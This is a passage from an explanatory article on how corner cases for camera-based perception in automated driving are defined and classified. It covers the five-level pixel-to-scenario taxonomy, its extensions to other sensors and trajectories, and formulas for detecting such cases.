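# Corner case taxonomies for visual perception in automated driving

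## What is a corner case, and why sort them into types?

In automated driving, a corner case is a rare or difficult input or situation that the driving system may handle badly. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021) describes 28 of them for a car that relies on its camera. In one, the car drives through a tunnel on a sunny day, and the light at the exit overexposes the image. In another, a bear stands in the middle of a residential street. In a third, a person completely hidden behind a large construction trailer at the roadside steps onto the road as the car passes.

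All three cases could end in a crash, but for different reasons. At the tunnel exit, the road ahead may be ordinary, but the image doesn't show it. The bear is sharp in the image, but the software has probably never been trained on one. At the trailer, the camera and software may both be working properly, since the person is completely hidden until very late. A camera that handles bright light better would help at the tunnel exit, and training on pictures of bears would help with the bear. Neither would do much about the trailer, where the sensible response is to slow down beforehand. Corner case taxonomies are attempts to sort such cases by type, so that developers can tell which remedy each one needs.

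### How camera perception works

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. For camera images, this is usually done by a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect road images, and people label them, marking which pixels show road, which show a car and so on. During training, an algorithm runs the images through the network, compares the output with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights and install the network in a car. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so the network learns to recognise pedestrians only from the labelled examples.

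One common task for such a network is semantic segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, used 19 classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. For each pixel *i* of the frame at time *t*, their network computes a score P_t(i, s) between 0 and 1 for every class *s*. The pixel then gets the class with the highest score:

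m_t(i) = argmax_s P_t(i, s)

The result, the mask, looks like a street coloured in with 19 crayons.

The list of 19 classes has no animal class and no "none of these" option. The network still scores each of a bear's pixels for all 19 classes and picks the highest, so it labels the bear as a person, vegetation, or a patchwork of several classes. The mistake doesn't reliably produce a low score, either. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) report in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, that image classifiers often make high-confidence predictions on inputs unlike their training data.

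Intersection over union, the usual metric for segmentation masks, can also hide the problem. It divides the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to a class by the sum of those pixels, the false positives and the false negatives, TP / (TP + FP + FN). A network can have an excellent average score over thousands of ordinary frames even if it would fail the first time it encountered a bear.

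The training distribution is the pattern of inputs and labels that the training images represent. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs that this pattern makes likely. The classical assumption in machine learning is that a model will work under the same conditions it was trained in, but Houben and colleagues note that real deployments often break this assumption, for instance when the weather or the camera setup changes. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman imagines training data with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A frozen road lies far outside both clusters. A road still damp after rain lies between them, and the system might arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet.

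Koopman adds a less obvious case, in which an event is a normal part of the world but is absent from the sample because it is so rare. The odds of a Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so someone who studied a million tickets would almost certainly see none, and would be wrong to conclude that the lottery doesn't pay one. Severe crashes may be missing from a sample for a similar reason.

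Describing events over time requires two more terms, scene and scenario. Most later work follows the definitions that Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues gave in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a scene as a snapshot and a scenario as a series of successive scenes. One second before the person steps out, the scene is a street with a parked trailer, so the problem appears only in the scenario.

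Every driving system has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. Draft UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and expected traffic, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A narrow domain avoids some problems, for example by keeping the car out of snow, but a bear can still wander onto a residential street. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that novel situations can arise even within a well-specified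 domain.

### Rare, new, difficult, dangerous

Definitions of corner cases tend to combine several properties. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), for instance, applies the term to "unusual, new, and potentially dangerous situations". It helps to distinguish whether a case is rare in the world, new to the model, difficult for the model, or dangerous to people, because any one of these can occur without the others.

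A vintage car parked at the kerb is a rare sight, but its rarity causes no problem if the training images include a handful of such cars and the network labels it "car". Railroad crossings are common, and one with open gates, an example from Breitenstein and colleagues' list, is safe to drive over. If the training images happened to include no crossings, this one would be new to the model, but it need not be difficult as long as the network still labels the road as road.

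Perception can fail in conditions where a human would not expect difficulty. Safe Autonomy's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), which reprints parts of a paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, gives the example of a light haze. Such haze may be neither rare nor absent from the training data, and on an empty road it endangers nobody. A situation can also be dangerous without being unusual or hard to perceive. Overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane is an everyday manoeuvre, and a collision is possible even if the network was trained on many cyclists and labels this one correctly.

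Most real cases mix the four. Encounters with school buses, for example, are both difficult and dangerous, and robotaxis have had trouble with them. Tech Brew (2026) reported that such situations don't count as edge cases because they are relatively common. A search for only rare events would miss them.

Newness causes the most disagreement because it depends on which training data is used. Breitenstein and colleagues classify the person behind the trailer as "unknown" and dangerous. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, describe nearly the same event, a pedestrian jumping out from behind a car, as risky but known, and say the challenge is how the car adapts its driving. Both descriptions can be correct for different training sets. Schmidt and colleagues also object to calling a traffic jam an anomaly, as some of the literature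 does. The existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive by themselves under limited conditions, operate only in traffic jams.

The four properties also require different evidence. Counting how often something appears in traffic shows whether it is rare, and searching the training set shows whether it is new. Judging difficulty requires running the model. Danger depends on speeds, distances and who is in the way, so a photograph may not be enough to judge it.

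### From test engineering to neural networks

The word "corner" comes from geometry. If a device has *n* settings, each with a lowest and a highest permitted value, the permitted combinations fill a box in *n* dimensions. Pushing one setting to its limit takes the device to the edge of the box, and pushing all of them to their limits takes it into one of 2^n corners. Ten settings give 1,024 corners. Chip makers test for this by fabricating circuits at the extremes of the production process and running them at extremes of voltage and temperature. They sometimes combine two or three of these extremes, because a circuit may pass each test separately but fail the combination.

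In driving, "corner case" came to cover combinations of normal values. Koopman, Kane and Black, in the paper that Safe Autonomy excerpts, give the example of an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these, but the combination might be rare. They reserve "edge case" for a rare situation that needs specific design attention, which includes some corner cases and also single surprises such as a unique road sign. If the system handles the combination in their example without special work, they don't count it as an edge case. An edge case also stops being one once engineers have found it and dealt with it.

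According to Rahmani and colleagues, *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case* (Vater, Sonntag and colleagues, 2023) defines an edge case as the boundary of one parameter and a corner case as a combination of normal parameters. The paper also includes the word "novel" in its definition of an edge case, to cover new arrivals such as the e-scooter, which need not be rare.

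Even a single organisation changed its definition within months. In January 2020, BSI's *Corner case* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defined the term as parameter values that are each within the system's capabilities but together form a rare condition that challenges those capabilities. By June, the entry described a "rare but plausible combination" of values and no longer mentioned a challenge. The companion entry, BSI's *Edge case* (2022), changed in the same way and now covers a single rare but plausible value.

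This vocabulary fits neural networks badly. A camera image has millions of values, and pushing them to their limits produces white or black pixels, not unusual objects such as bears. Researchers who applied software testing to neural networks therefore looked at how the networks behaved. DeepTest, a framework from 2018, alters road images and checks relations that should hold. For example, changing the contrast should not change the steering angle. DeepXplore, from 2017, takes an image that three networks classify and changes it until their answers differ. Both frameworks identify a corner case by faulty or inconsistent output, however common the original image was. Houben and colleagues, who describe the two frameworks, find that the literature uses "corner case" to mean either faulty behaviour or a rare combination, and they adopt the first meaning.

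Koopman's use of the term has also shifted, though towards what the training data covers. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) counts anything that training has insufficiently addressed as an edge case, whether or not a person would consider it rare or extreme. One case behind this view is an early perception system that Koopman's team found had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither construction zones nor rainy days, when yellow raincoats are not rare.

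The terms "corner case" and "edge case" have no agreed definitions. *Proceedings Workshop Edge cases* (2021), which records a workshop held by the EU project ARCADE, noted that a German-American specification and a UN working group used different definitions, and called for more work on the terminology. Three years later, Rahmani and colleagues still found no unified definition of "edge case". They reviewed research under both names because authors often use them interchangeably.

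### What the sorting is for

These terms are so loose that two engineers can agree their system needs more corner cases when one means glare and the other means unfamiliar animals. A taxonomy first of all gives them a shared vocabulary.

Sorting corner cases into types also helps with choosing data. Test fleets record far more video than anyone can label, so Bolte and colleagues propose an automatic detector that would search the recordings and keep a limited amount of unusual material for training. Without categories, such a detector could return a thousand frames of low sun and still leave too few examples of unfamiliar objects. When no recordings exist, someone has to stage the scenes, and Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their 28 examples almost as stage directions for that purpose.

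For testing, Bogdoll and colleagues want machine-readable descriptions that give the level and type of each corner case and the road users involved. A simulator could then generate many variants of a case, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead under a low winter sun. Developers could also use the descriptions to check which kinds of corner case a dataset contains or lacks.

The choice of detection method also depends on the type of corner case. Glare and unknown objects can show up in a single image, but detecting a temporarily hidden pedestrian requires a sequence of images. The type may also indicate which sensor to trust. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that in glare, the car could give more weight to radar or to lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

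In 2019, Bolte and colleagues defined a corner case as a non-predictable relevant object or class in a relevant location. The best-known taxonomy, which came from TU Braunschweig and Volkswagen in 2020, is part of the same line of work. It has five levels, ordered by how complex detection should be in theory: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. The tunnel exit belongs to the pixel level, the bear to the object level and the person behind the trailer to the scenario level.

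## What are the levels of the standard taxonomy?

Jasmin Breitenstein, Jan-Aike Termöhlen, Daniel Lipinski and Tim Fingscheidt introduced the five-level scheme in *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2020). Three of the levels are subdivided, which makes nine types in all. In 2021, Breitenstein and colleagues published 28 example situations, three for each type except domain shift, which has four. The table shows two examples for each type. Its definitions follow the 2020 wording, which Bogdoll (2025) quotes in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation that builds on the scheme.

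| Level | Type | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Global outlier | All or many pixels fall outside the expected range | Badly adjusted headlights blind the camera at night; the car turns west into the setting sun |
| Pixel | Local outlier | One or a few pixels fall outside the expected range | Pixels are dead after the camera fell down; a leaf lands on the windshield |
| Domain | Domain shift | The surroundings change in appearance but not in meaning | Piles of snow line the streets; a car trained on city images drives into the countryside |
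| Object | Single-point anomaly | An object is of a kind not seen in training | A bear stands in a residential street; a person with a rollator, a wheeled walking frame, crosses at a traffic light |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A known object is in an unusual place | A storm has blown a tree onto the street; a car is parked on the sidewalk |
| Scene | Collective anomaly | Known objects appear in a quantity not seen in training | A demonstration fills the street; roadworks add many extra signs to a crossroads |
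| Scenario | Risky scenario | The pattern of events is known from training but could end in a collision | The car overtakes a cyclist; two cars squeeze past each other in a narrow street |
| Scenario | Novel scenario | The pattern is unknown but doesn't raise the risk of collision | The car joins a freeway for the first time; it crosses a railroad with the gates open |
| Scenario | Anomalous scenario | The pattern is unknown and a collision is quite likely | Another car cuts in without indicating; a driver ignores a stop sign at a blind crossroads |

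"Known" here means known from the training data. Joining a freeway, for example, counts as unknown for a network whose training data contains lane changes and turns but no freeway entrance, even though it is familiar to human drivers.

### Why the order runs from pixel to scenario

Breitenstein and colleagues say that the theoretical complexity of detection "typically" increases from the pixel level to the scenario level, but they give no formula or measurements for it. The increase is easiest to understand by considering what information a detector would need at each level.

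Overexposure affects most or all of an image, so the detector only has to classify the whole frame as overexposed or not. Overexposed frames also look fairly alike. Dead pixels cover very little of the image, but developers can add them to ordinary pictures to make as many labelled examples as they want.

Domain-level corner cases can't be detected from the image alone. Snow is a domain shift only if the training images had none, so the detector needs a measure of how much new images differ from the training images. Unknown objects are even harder to detect because nobody can list them in advance, and a detector trained to find bears might still miss a lion.

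In a scene-level case, the network can recognize every object in the image, but detecting the case also requires information about what is normal on a street, such as where cars usually stand and how many people usually cross at once. At the scenario level, each frame may look normal on its own. For example, a car in the next lane looks normal, and so does the same car two metres further to the right, but only the sequence of frames shows that it is cutting in.

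This is a plausible argument, but it concerns detection and doesn't rank the levels by harm. In *What Does Really Count*, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) ran a segmentation network on street images hand-picked to fit the types. The mean intersection over union was 80.1% on the object-level images, against 80.2% on the full validation set. It fell to 54.1% on images from the domain level, which is near the bottom of the scheme, and ranged from 76% to 79% for the other types. There were only three images per type, the motion blur in the hardware examples was simulated, and scenarios were left out because the network processes single images.

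### The debt to general anomaly detection

The names of three types come from an older, general division of anomalies. Bogdoll traces the driving scheme partly to Chandola's widely used survey of anomaly detection. The same division is used for *self-supervised* methods, which learn from unlabelled data, and *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) explains it with everyday examples. A point anomaly is a single item that breaks the pattern, such as one cat picture in a collection of dog pictures. A contextual anomaly is abnormal only in its context, such as a temperature of 25 °C in Germany in January. A collective anomaly is a group of items that are abnormal together, even if each would be normal on its own.

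The bear is a point anomaly, the fallen tree is a contextual anomaly, and the demonstration is a collective anomaly. Breitenstein and colleagues placed pixel faults and domain shifts below these three types, and events that unfold over time above them.

The driving scheme changed the borrowed terms slightly. In it, "collective" covers only the objects within one scene, and sequences have their own level. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) counts a sudden jump in a series of measurements as a collective anomaly, since no single measurement has to be odd. By that usage, the car that cuts in would also be a collective anomaly, because each frame looks normal on its own.

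Under the same typology, an analyst must specify the context before looking for contextual anomalies. The driving scheme doesn't specify whether an "unusual location" is an unusual place on the street or an unusual position in the image. Its examples, such as the car on the sidewalk, suggest the street. A detector that works from pixel positions would use the image, and an object's location can be unusual in one but not the other.

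### Three scenario types and a fourth cell

Breitenstein and colleagues label each scenario type as known or unknown and as potentially dangerous or not. Their three types cover three of the four possible combinations.

| | Potential for collision | No particular potential for collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Known from training** | Risky scenario: overtaking a cyclist | Ordinary driving, such as following an empty road |
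| **Unknown** | Anomalous scenario: a car ignores a stop sign | Novel scenario: a railroad crossing with open gates |

The fourth cell has no name in the scheme because it holds the traffic that a corner case is supposed to stand out from.

Deciding whether a scenario has potential for collision, and whether it is known, takes judgement. All driving carries some potential for collision, so someone has to decide how much is enough. The 2020 definitions also use degrees, describing a risky scenario as having a potential for collision and an anomalous scenario as having a "high potential". The 2021 paper counts a scenario as known if training included something "in a similar fashion", which leaves open whether overtaking a cyclist in the rain is similar enough to overtaking one in sunshine.

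Bogdoll's dissertation defines an external anomaly as an occurrence around the car that has a low likelihood given the training data. A risky scenario from the 2020 scheme can't meet that definition, because the scheme defines it as a known pattern. Bogdoll therefore drops the requirement that the pattern be known and separates risky from anomalous scenarios by their potential for collision alone. This makes the scheme more consistent, but the two categories now differ only in degree, and he doesn't state a threshold between them.

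### One drive, frame by frame

To see how the types work together, suppose a network was trained on daytime images of German cities. The images include cyclists and trees but no snow, no railroad crossings and never more than 30 people at once. A car with this network sets off on a February afternoon, and its camera takes 20 frames a second.

- **Frame 1:** The car is in an underground garage. Three dead pixels near the top of the image are black, and they stay black for the whole drive. This is a local outlier.
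- **Frame 400:** At the garage exit, most of the image turns white, which makes a global outlier. The camera adjusts, and by frame 420 the street is visible again.
- **Frame 420:** Snow lies along both sides of the street. The domain shift begins here and lasts until the car is home.
- **Frame 3,000:** Two hundred people with banners are walking across a junction. The network knows the class "person", but not in this quantity, so this is a collective anomaly.
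- **Frame 9,000:** A tree lies across the right-hand lane. The network may correctly label it as vegetation. It is a contextual anomaly because of where it is.
- **Frames 12,000 to 12,160:** The car overtakes a cyclist, which takes eight seconds. This is a risky scenario, and no single frame contains all of it.
- **Frames 13,500 to 13,600:** The car drives over a railroad crossing with open gates, a novel scenario.

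At frame 15,000, the car is travelling at 30 km/h, about 42 centimetres per frame. The sun is just above the roofs and has turned much of the image white. A large trailer is parked on the right. In frame 15,010, the front wheel of a rollator appears beyond the trailer, a few dozen pixels in size. By frame 15,020, the person pushing it is in the lane, and the car has travelled a little over eight metres since frame 15,000.

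The last frame fits five types at once. The glare is a global outlier, the dead pixels are a local outlier, and the snow is still a domain shift. The rollator is a single-point anomaly, and the person's sudden appearance completes an anomalous scenario.

The labels also apply to different stretches of the recording. The domain shift covers almost the entire drive, the rollator covers a small patch of a few frames, and the scenario covers the whole second. If developers can store only one label per clip, they need a rule for choosing it, which the scheme doesn't provide. Choosing the highest level would be simple, but then a search for overexposed images would miss this clip.

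### Where the authors' examples strain the definitions

One of the four examples of a domain shift is a holiday trip from continental Europe to Great Britain, where everyone drives on the left. The 2020 definition describes a domain shift as a change in appearance "but not in semantics". British streets do look somewhat different, but the example concerns a change in what a car's position means. A car approaching on the right-hand side of the road is ordinary traffic in Kent but a wrong-way driver in Braunschweig.

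Whether this change counts as semantic depends on the task. For a segmentation network, a car has the same label on either side of the road, so "domain shift" is defensible. For the software that plans the route through traffic, the same position now means something different, and a roundabout runs the other way. The scheme is meant for visual perception, which favours classing the change as a domain shift. It also gives "change in location" as a general example of a domain shift, and this includes a move to a new country.

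There is also a case for calling it a scene-level anomaly. To find objects in unusual places, the 2023 study computed a location prior for each class, a map of where the class tends to appear in the training images:

P(i | s) = n(i, s) / max_j n(j, s)

Here n(i, s) is the number of training images in which pixel *i* has class *s*, and the denominator is the highest count for that class at any pixel. A value near 1 marks a usual place for the class, and a value near 0 an unusual one. The map for "person" had slightly higher values on the right, which Breitenstein and colleagues attributed to right-hand traffic, with the sidewalk to the right of the car. In Britain, the nearer sidewalk is on the left, so pedestrians on it would score as slightly out of place, and a single domain shift would look like many mild contextual anomalies.

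An evening traffic jam is one of the three examples of a collective anomaly, but it happens every weekday, and Schmidt and colleagues object to treating jams as anomalies, as noted earlier. A jam can still meet the definition, which requires a quantity not seen in training, because a dataset may contain no jams. But the label then depends on a count. If the fullest training image has 40 cars, an image with 41 meets the definition, though the extra car is unlikely to cause the network problems. Breitenstein and colleagues propose detecting these anomalies by counting the objects of each class, and they concede that this needs a threshold but don't suggest a value. Almost any threshold would catch a demonstration, but whether ordinary busy traffic counts as an anomaly depends on the threshold chosen.

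On a sunny day, a pedestrian's shadow moves towards the street while a wall still hides the pedestrian. The taxonomy lists this as a single-point anomaly, like the bear. The 19 classes from the earlier segmentation example include no "shadow", so in one sense the shadow is an unknown object. But a network that labels those pixels "road" or "sidewalk" is correct. The shadow matters because somebody is about to follow it. Establishing that takes several frames, and the situation is close to the person behind the trailer, which is an anomalous scenario. Classifying the shadow as an object makes sense only if the aim is to teach the network to detect shadows themselves.

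A car on the sidewalk is a contextual anomaly, while a small car parked at right angles to its neighbours to fit a short gap is a novel scenario. Both are known objects parked oddly, but the second example also describes how the car looks as one approaches it. From a distance, it seems to be pulling out onto the street, and it becomes clear only up close that it isn't moving. Given a single photograph of each, most people would probably put them in the same class.

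Even the bear, the clearest example, can change category when the network's list of classes changes. If developers add "bear" to the list and retrain the network, the next bear is a contextual anomaly because it is now a known object in an unusual place.

### Would two people classify alike?

The same moment can be a corner case at every level, because the levels describe different things: the state of the image, the general surroundings, what an object is, how objects are arranged and what happens over time. Types within a level are more often mutually exclusive. For example, an object either belongs to one of the training classes or it doesn't. The two pixel types can still occur together, as they did in the invented drive.

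Later work also combines the classes. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) presents a machine-readable vocabulary for generating simulated corner cases, and one entry in its catalogue combines a collective anomaly with a novel scenario. The object-level example in the 2023 study is a crowded street with a dog and a stroller, so it could also illustrate a collective anomaly.

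There seems to be no published study of whether people who classify the same recordings independently choose the same levels. An overview of camera-based detection methods in Bogdoll's dissertation suggests they might not. It gives an anomaly level for each method. Of the several methods tested on Lost and Found, a public dataset of obstacles on the road, it puts some at the object level and others at the scene level, including two by the same lead author, Lis.

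This is weak evidence, because the levels describe the methods, and two methods can look for different things in the same images. But the obstacles fit both definitions. A crate on the road is an unknown object if the training classes include no crates, and a known object in an unusual place if they do. Two people might well agree on the level if they have the same training set in mind, but without one they would have to guess. If one team assigns fallen cargo to the object level and another to the scene level, their statistics on how often each level occurs can't be compared.

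### Layers and other sensors

The original scheme covers only cameras. In 2021, Heidecker, Breitenstein and others extended it to lidar and radar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*. They grouped the levels into three layers. The sensor layer covers problems with the measurement. The content layer contains the domain, object and scene levels, which cover what a single image or measurement shows. The temporal layer contains the scenario level. They also added a method layer for errors from the learned model.

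Each sensor has its own row of examples. Bogdoll and colleagues reproduce the following ones:

| Sensor | Hardware | Physical | Domain | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dead pixel, broken lens | Dirt on the lens, overexposure | Move between the EU and the US | Animal | People on a billboard |
| Lidar | Broken mirror, misaligned actuator | Black cars disappear | Shape of road markings | Dust cloud | Sweeper cleaning the sidewalk |
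| Radar | Low voltage, low temperature | Interference | Snow, rain | Lost objects | Demonstration, tree on the street |

The scenario-level examples are the same for each sensor: a person breaking a traffic rule, the car overtaking a cyclist, and an accident.

The separate rows are useful because sensors fail in different ways. A black car may reflect too little laser light for a lidar to detect it, but may still show up clearly in the camera image. A dust cloud can return enough laser light to look like an obstacle. The same scene can therefore be a corner case for one sensor and routine for another, so a label such as "physical level" is incomplete without the name of the sensor.

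The biggest change is at the bottom, where the hardware and physical levels replace the pixel level. The 2020 scheme divided pixel faults by how much of the image they affect. Dead pixels and dirt on the windshield were both local outliers, and overexposure was a global one. The 2021 version divides them by cause. Dead pixels are a hardware fault, while dirt and overexposure come from outside the camera and count as physical. This division is probably more practical for engineers, because a workshop can replace a broken camera but can't control sunlight. However, it no longer records how much of the image is affected, so a speck of dirt and a completely white image now share a level.

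Classifying corner cases by cause can also be difficult. The radar row lists low temperature as a hardware example, but cold usually comes from the weather, and the same row lists snow and rain under domain. A radar unit that fails on a freezing, snowy night could go under either heading. Bogdoll separates the two kinds of cause by origin, treating hardware faults as internal to the vehicle and physical effects as external, even though they show up in the sensor. This is enough to classify the broken mirror and the low sun, but not quite enough for the cold radar, where something outside the vehicle makes something inside it fail.

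The extended version is coarser at the higher levels. It puts contextual and collective anomalies in one cell and doesn't divide the scenario examples into risky, novel and anomalous. Some later work therefore mixes the two versions. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner take the three layers from the extension and keep the finer types from the original, so a simulated case can have both kinds of label.

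### A separate taxonomy for trajectories

In both versions, everything that happens over time has to fit into one level. Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues gave such events a taxonomy of their own in *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022). It has 31 categories and sorts trajectories instead of images. A trajectory is the path of a road user over time, stored as a series of states *x* that give position and orientation. The next state depends on the earlier ones, on control inputs and on context:

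p(x_{t+1} | x_t, …, x_1, u_t, C_d)

The inputs *u* include steering and braking. The context *C_d* includes the road, the weather, the traffic rules and the driver's intentions. Sensors record only a noisy version of each state. A trajectory is unexpected when a model estimated from the available data explains it badly.

Rösch and colleagues define a corner case trajectory as one that is highly relevant, and mostly also very rare and anomalous, so an unexpected trajectory isn't necessarily a corner case. In their example, a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. This matters a great deal for safe driving if an automated car is close, but hardly at all if the nearest one is far away. Relevance depends on the task, so the distant pedestrian may still be a corner case for someone training a model to predict how pedestrians walk.

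The columns of the taxonomy describe the data needed to recognise a case. Sometimes the path of the road user who causes it is enough. For example, a car's sideways acceleration shows that it is taking a sharp bend too fast. Recognising tailgating also requires the path of the car in front, and recognising a wrong-way drive down a one-way street requires information about the street. A right-of-way violation can only be recognised with all three. Developers can use this division to work out which cases they can't find in a given dataset. A car that runs a red light may follow the same path as one that crosses on green, and no algorithm can tell them apart without the state of the light.

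The rows describe the cause. Rösch and colleagues use one model of information processing for both human and automated drivers. It runs from perception through decision making and execution to the body, meaning the vehicle or the pedestrian's own body. Goals and risk tolerance influence the decisions. Limited attention, limited computing power or missing knowledge can disturb any of these steps. Another row covers the environment, and two cover errors in the dataset, such as a failed recording or a priority sign missing from the map. Seven of the ten rows have four cells each and three have one, which gives the 31 categories.

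The rows separate causes that the five-level scheme would probably group together as anomalous scenarios. For example, a driver may fail to yield because they overlooked a sign (perception), chose not to yield (goals and risk tolerance), braked too weakly and rolled into the junction (execution), or had their view blocked (environment). The distinction matters for repairs, because better sign recognition would help only with the overlooked sign.

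The categories overlap here too, as Rösch and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a driver who takes another car's right of way because the low winter sun is blinding. The cause could be the environment, perception, since a more observant driver might have seen the other car in time, or risk tolerance, since a more careful one would have approached slowly. They conclude that it is generally impossible to assign every situation to a single category, and that assigning several can be better. Researchers who classify human error have long had the same problem, because when one cause leads to another, the choice of "the" cause depends on what the classification is for.

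Rösch and colleagues' own applications of the taxonomy show how much judgement it requires. In a simulated accident at a two-lane roundabout, a bus lets a cyclist pass, but the driver of a car beside the bus can't see the cyclist and hits them. The taxonomy's table has an environment cell for taking the right of way because of an obstructed view, which seems to fit. Rösch and colleagues instead classify the case under decision making, because they argue that the driver should have allowed for hidden road users. Both classifications are reasonable, but they suggest different remedies.

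The other case comes from real traffic. Fourteen cameras recorded 13 hours of it at a research intersection in Braunschweig, where drivers keep making U-turns despite a sign that forbids them. To find these turns, the team drew virtual loops at the entry and exit of the junction and looked for paths that crossed both. The team classifies the U-turns under knowledge, but warns that paths and surroundings often aren't enough to tell whether missing knowledge was the cause. For example, a driver who has never noticed the sign can take the same path as one who ignores it. The team advises against using the knowledge row to classify datasets.

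## Does a corner case lie in the world, the training data or the model?

The forbidden U-turns in Braunschweig are hard to classify because they may depend on the driver's reasons, which a camera can't record. It can also be hard to say where the cause of a perception error lies. Suppose a crate has fallen off a truck and the network labels it "road". Crates are unusual in a lane, the training images may have contained none, and a different network might have noticed this one. Researchers disagree about which of these facts makes the image a corner case. Three groups have expressed their answers as formulas, which often give different results for the same image.

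### An object the system can't predict

Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as an object of a relevant class, in a relevant location, that the driving system can't predict. They argue that if a new or critical situation is technically predictable, the system will act on it, so it needn't count as a corner case. Requiring a relevant class and location excludes unpredictable events that don't affect the drive, such as an aircraft suddenly appearing in the sky or a pedestrian doing something strange far from the car's path.

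They turn these conditions into a score for each video frame, in four steps.

1. A prediction network receives the last few frames and predicts the current one. The error at pixel *i* is the difference between the predicted and the actual brightness, e(i) = x̂(i) − x(i).
2. A segmentation network labels every pixel. The detector sets the error to zero unless the label is one of the eight classes that can move: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle or bicycle.
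3. The detector squares the remaining errors, weights them by their height in the image and adds them up:

   ε′ = Σ_i e(i)² · (1 − h_i / (H − 1))

   Here H is the number of rows in the image and h_i is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom. The bottom row has a weight of 1 and the top row a weight of 0.
4. The detector rescales the sum to a range from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest sums in a set of frames:

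   ε = (ε′ − min ε′) / (max ε′ − min ε′)

The weighting treats objects lower in the image as closer to the car. Bolte and colleagues chose it for simplicity and note that a real system would typically measure distance with lidar. As a side effect, a pedestrian's shoes count for more than their head.

The table works through four invented pixels in an image with 256 rows, the height that Bolte and colleagues used.

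| What the pixel shows | Label | Error | Row | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb | Person | 40 | 51 | 0.8 | 1,280 |
| Distant car changing lanes | Car | 40 | 153 | 0.4 | 640 |
| Parked car | Car | 2 | 102 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Crate falling off a truck | Road | 90 | 51 | 0.8 | 0 |

The sum is 1,922.4. The crate has by far the largest error, but it contributes nothing because the network labeled it "road". If the network had labeled it a car, that one pixel would have added 6,480. The score can therefore detect known road users who behave unexpectedly, but it detects an unknown object only if the network mistakes it for something that moves. Bolte and colleagues acknowledge that networks assign unknown objects to known classes, and they leave the problem to a future detector for anomalies in single images.

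The rescaling also makes a frame's score depend on the other frames in the data. Suppose a camera records twenty minutes of quiet suburban driving, and the sums range from 200 to 2,000. The frame with 2,000 gets a score of 1, even if it shows only a car pulling out a little faster than expected. If someone then adds a recording of a near-crash with a sum of 50,000, the suburban frame's score drops to about 0.04.

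This is not a serious problem for selecting footage, because the user wants the most unusual part of what is available, but a warning system in a moving car needs a fixed scale. Bolte and colleagues suggest rescaling over all frames so far or over separate validation data. If the scale used the frames so far, the second frame of almost any drive would score exactly 0 or 1, since it is either the lowest or the highest yet. Validation data would give a stable scale, although a frame more surprising than anything in that data would score above 1.

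Bolte and colleagues tried the detector on a demo video from Cityscapes, a public dataset of street images. The highest score went to a woman who suddenly crossed the street in a bend, a convincing corner case. An oncoming car close to the camera also scored high, although oncoming cars are common. The prediction network had been trained on only two other demo videos, and a better-trained one might have predicted the car. There was no dataset of labelled corner cases, so they couldn't calculate how many the detector missed.

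Prediction errors also tended to be higher in areas with fine detail, so the team blurred both the predicted and the actual image before comparing them. Whether a street scene counts as unpredictable therefore depends as much on the network and the filter as on the scene itself.

### Errors weighted by relevance

Heidecker et al. (2024) reviewed the literature and found four groups of definitions. One of their examples, a pedestrian in a green shirt in front of a green hedge, illustrates the differences. Under definitions based on erroneous behaviour, the image is a corner case if the network misses the pedestrian. Under those based on relevance, it also matters whether the pedestrian is important for the driving task, for example because the car is close. For novelty definitions, the image is a corner case if the training images include nothing similar. For definitions based on information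 gain, it is a corner case if training on more images like it would improve the network, even if such images are common.

Some definitions fit more than one group. Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, count an input *x* as a corner case if the network gives it the wrong class after a small perturbation:

DL(x + perturbation) ≠ label(x)

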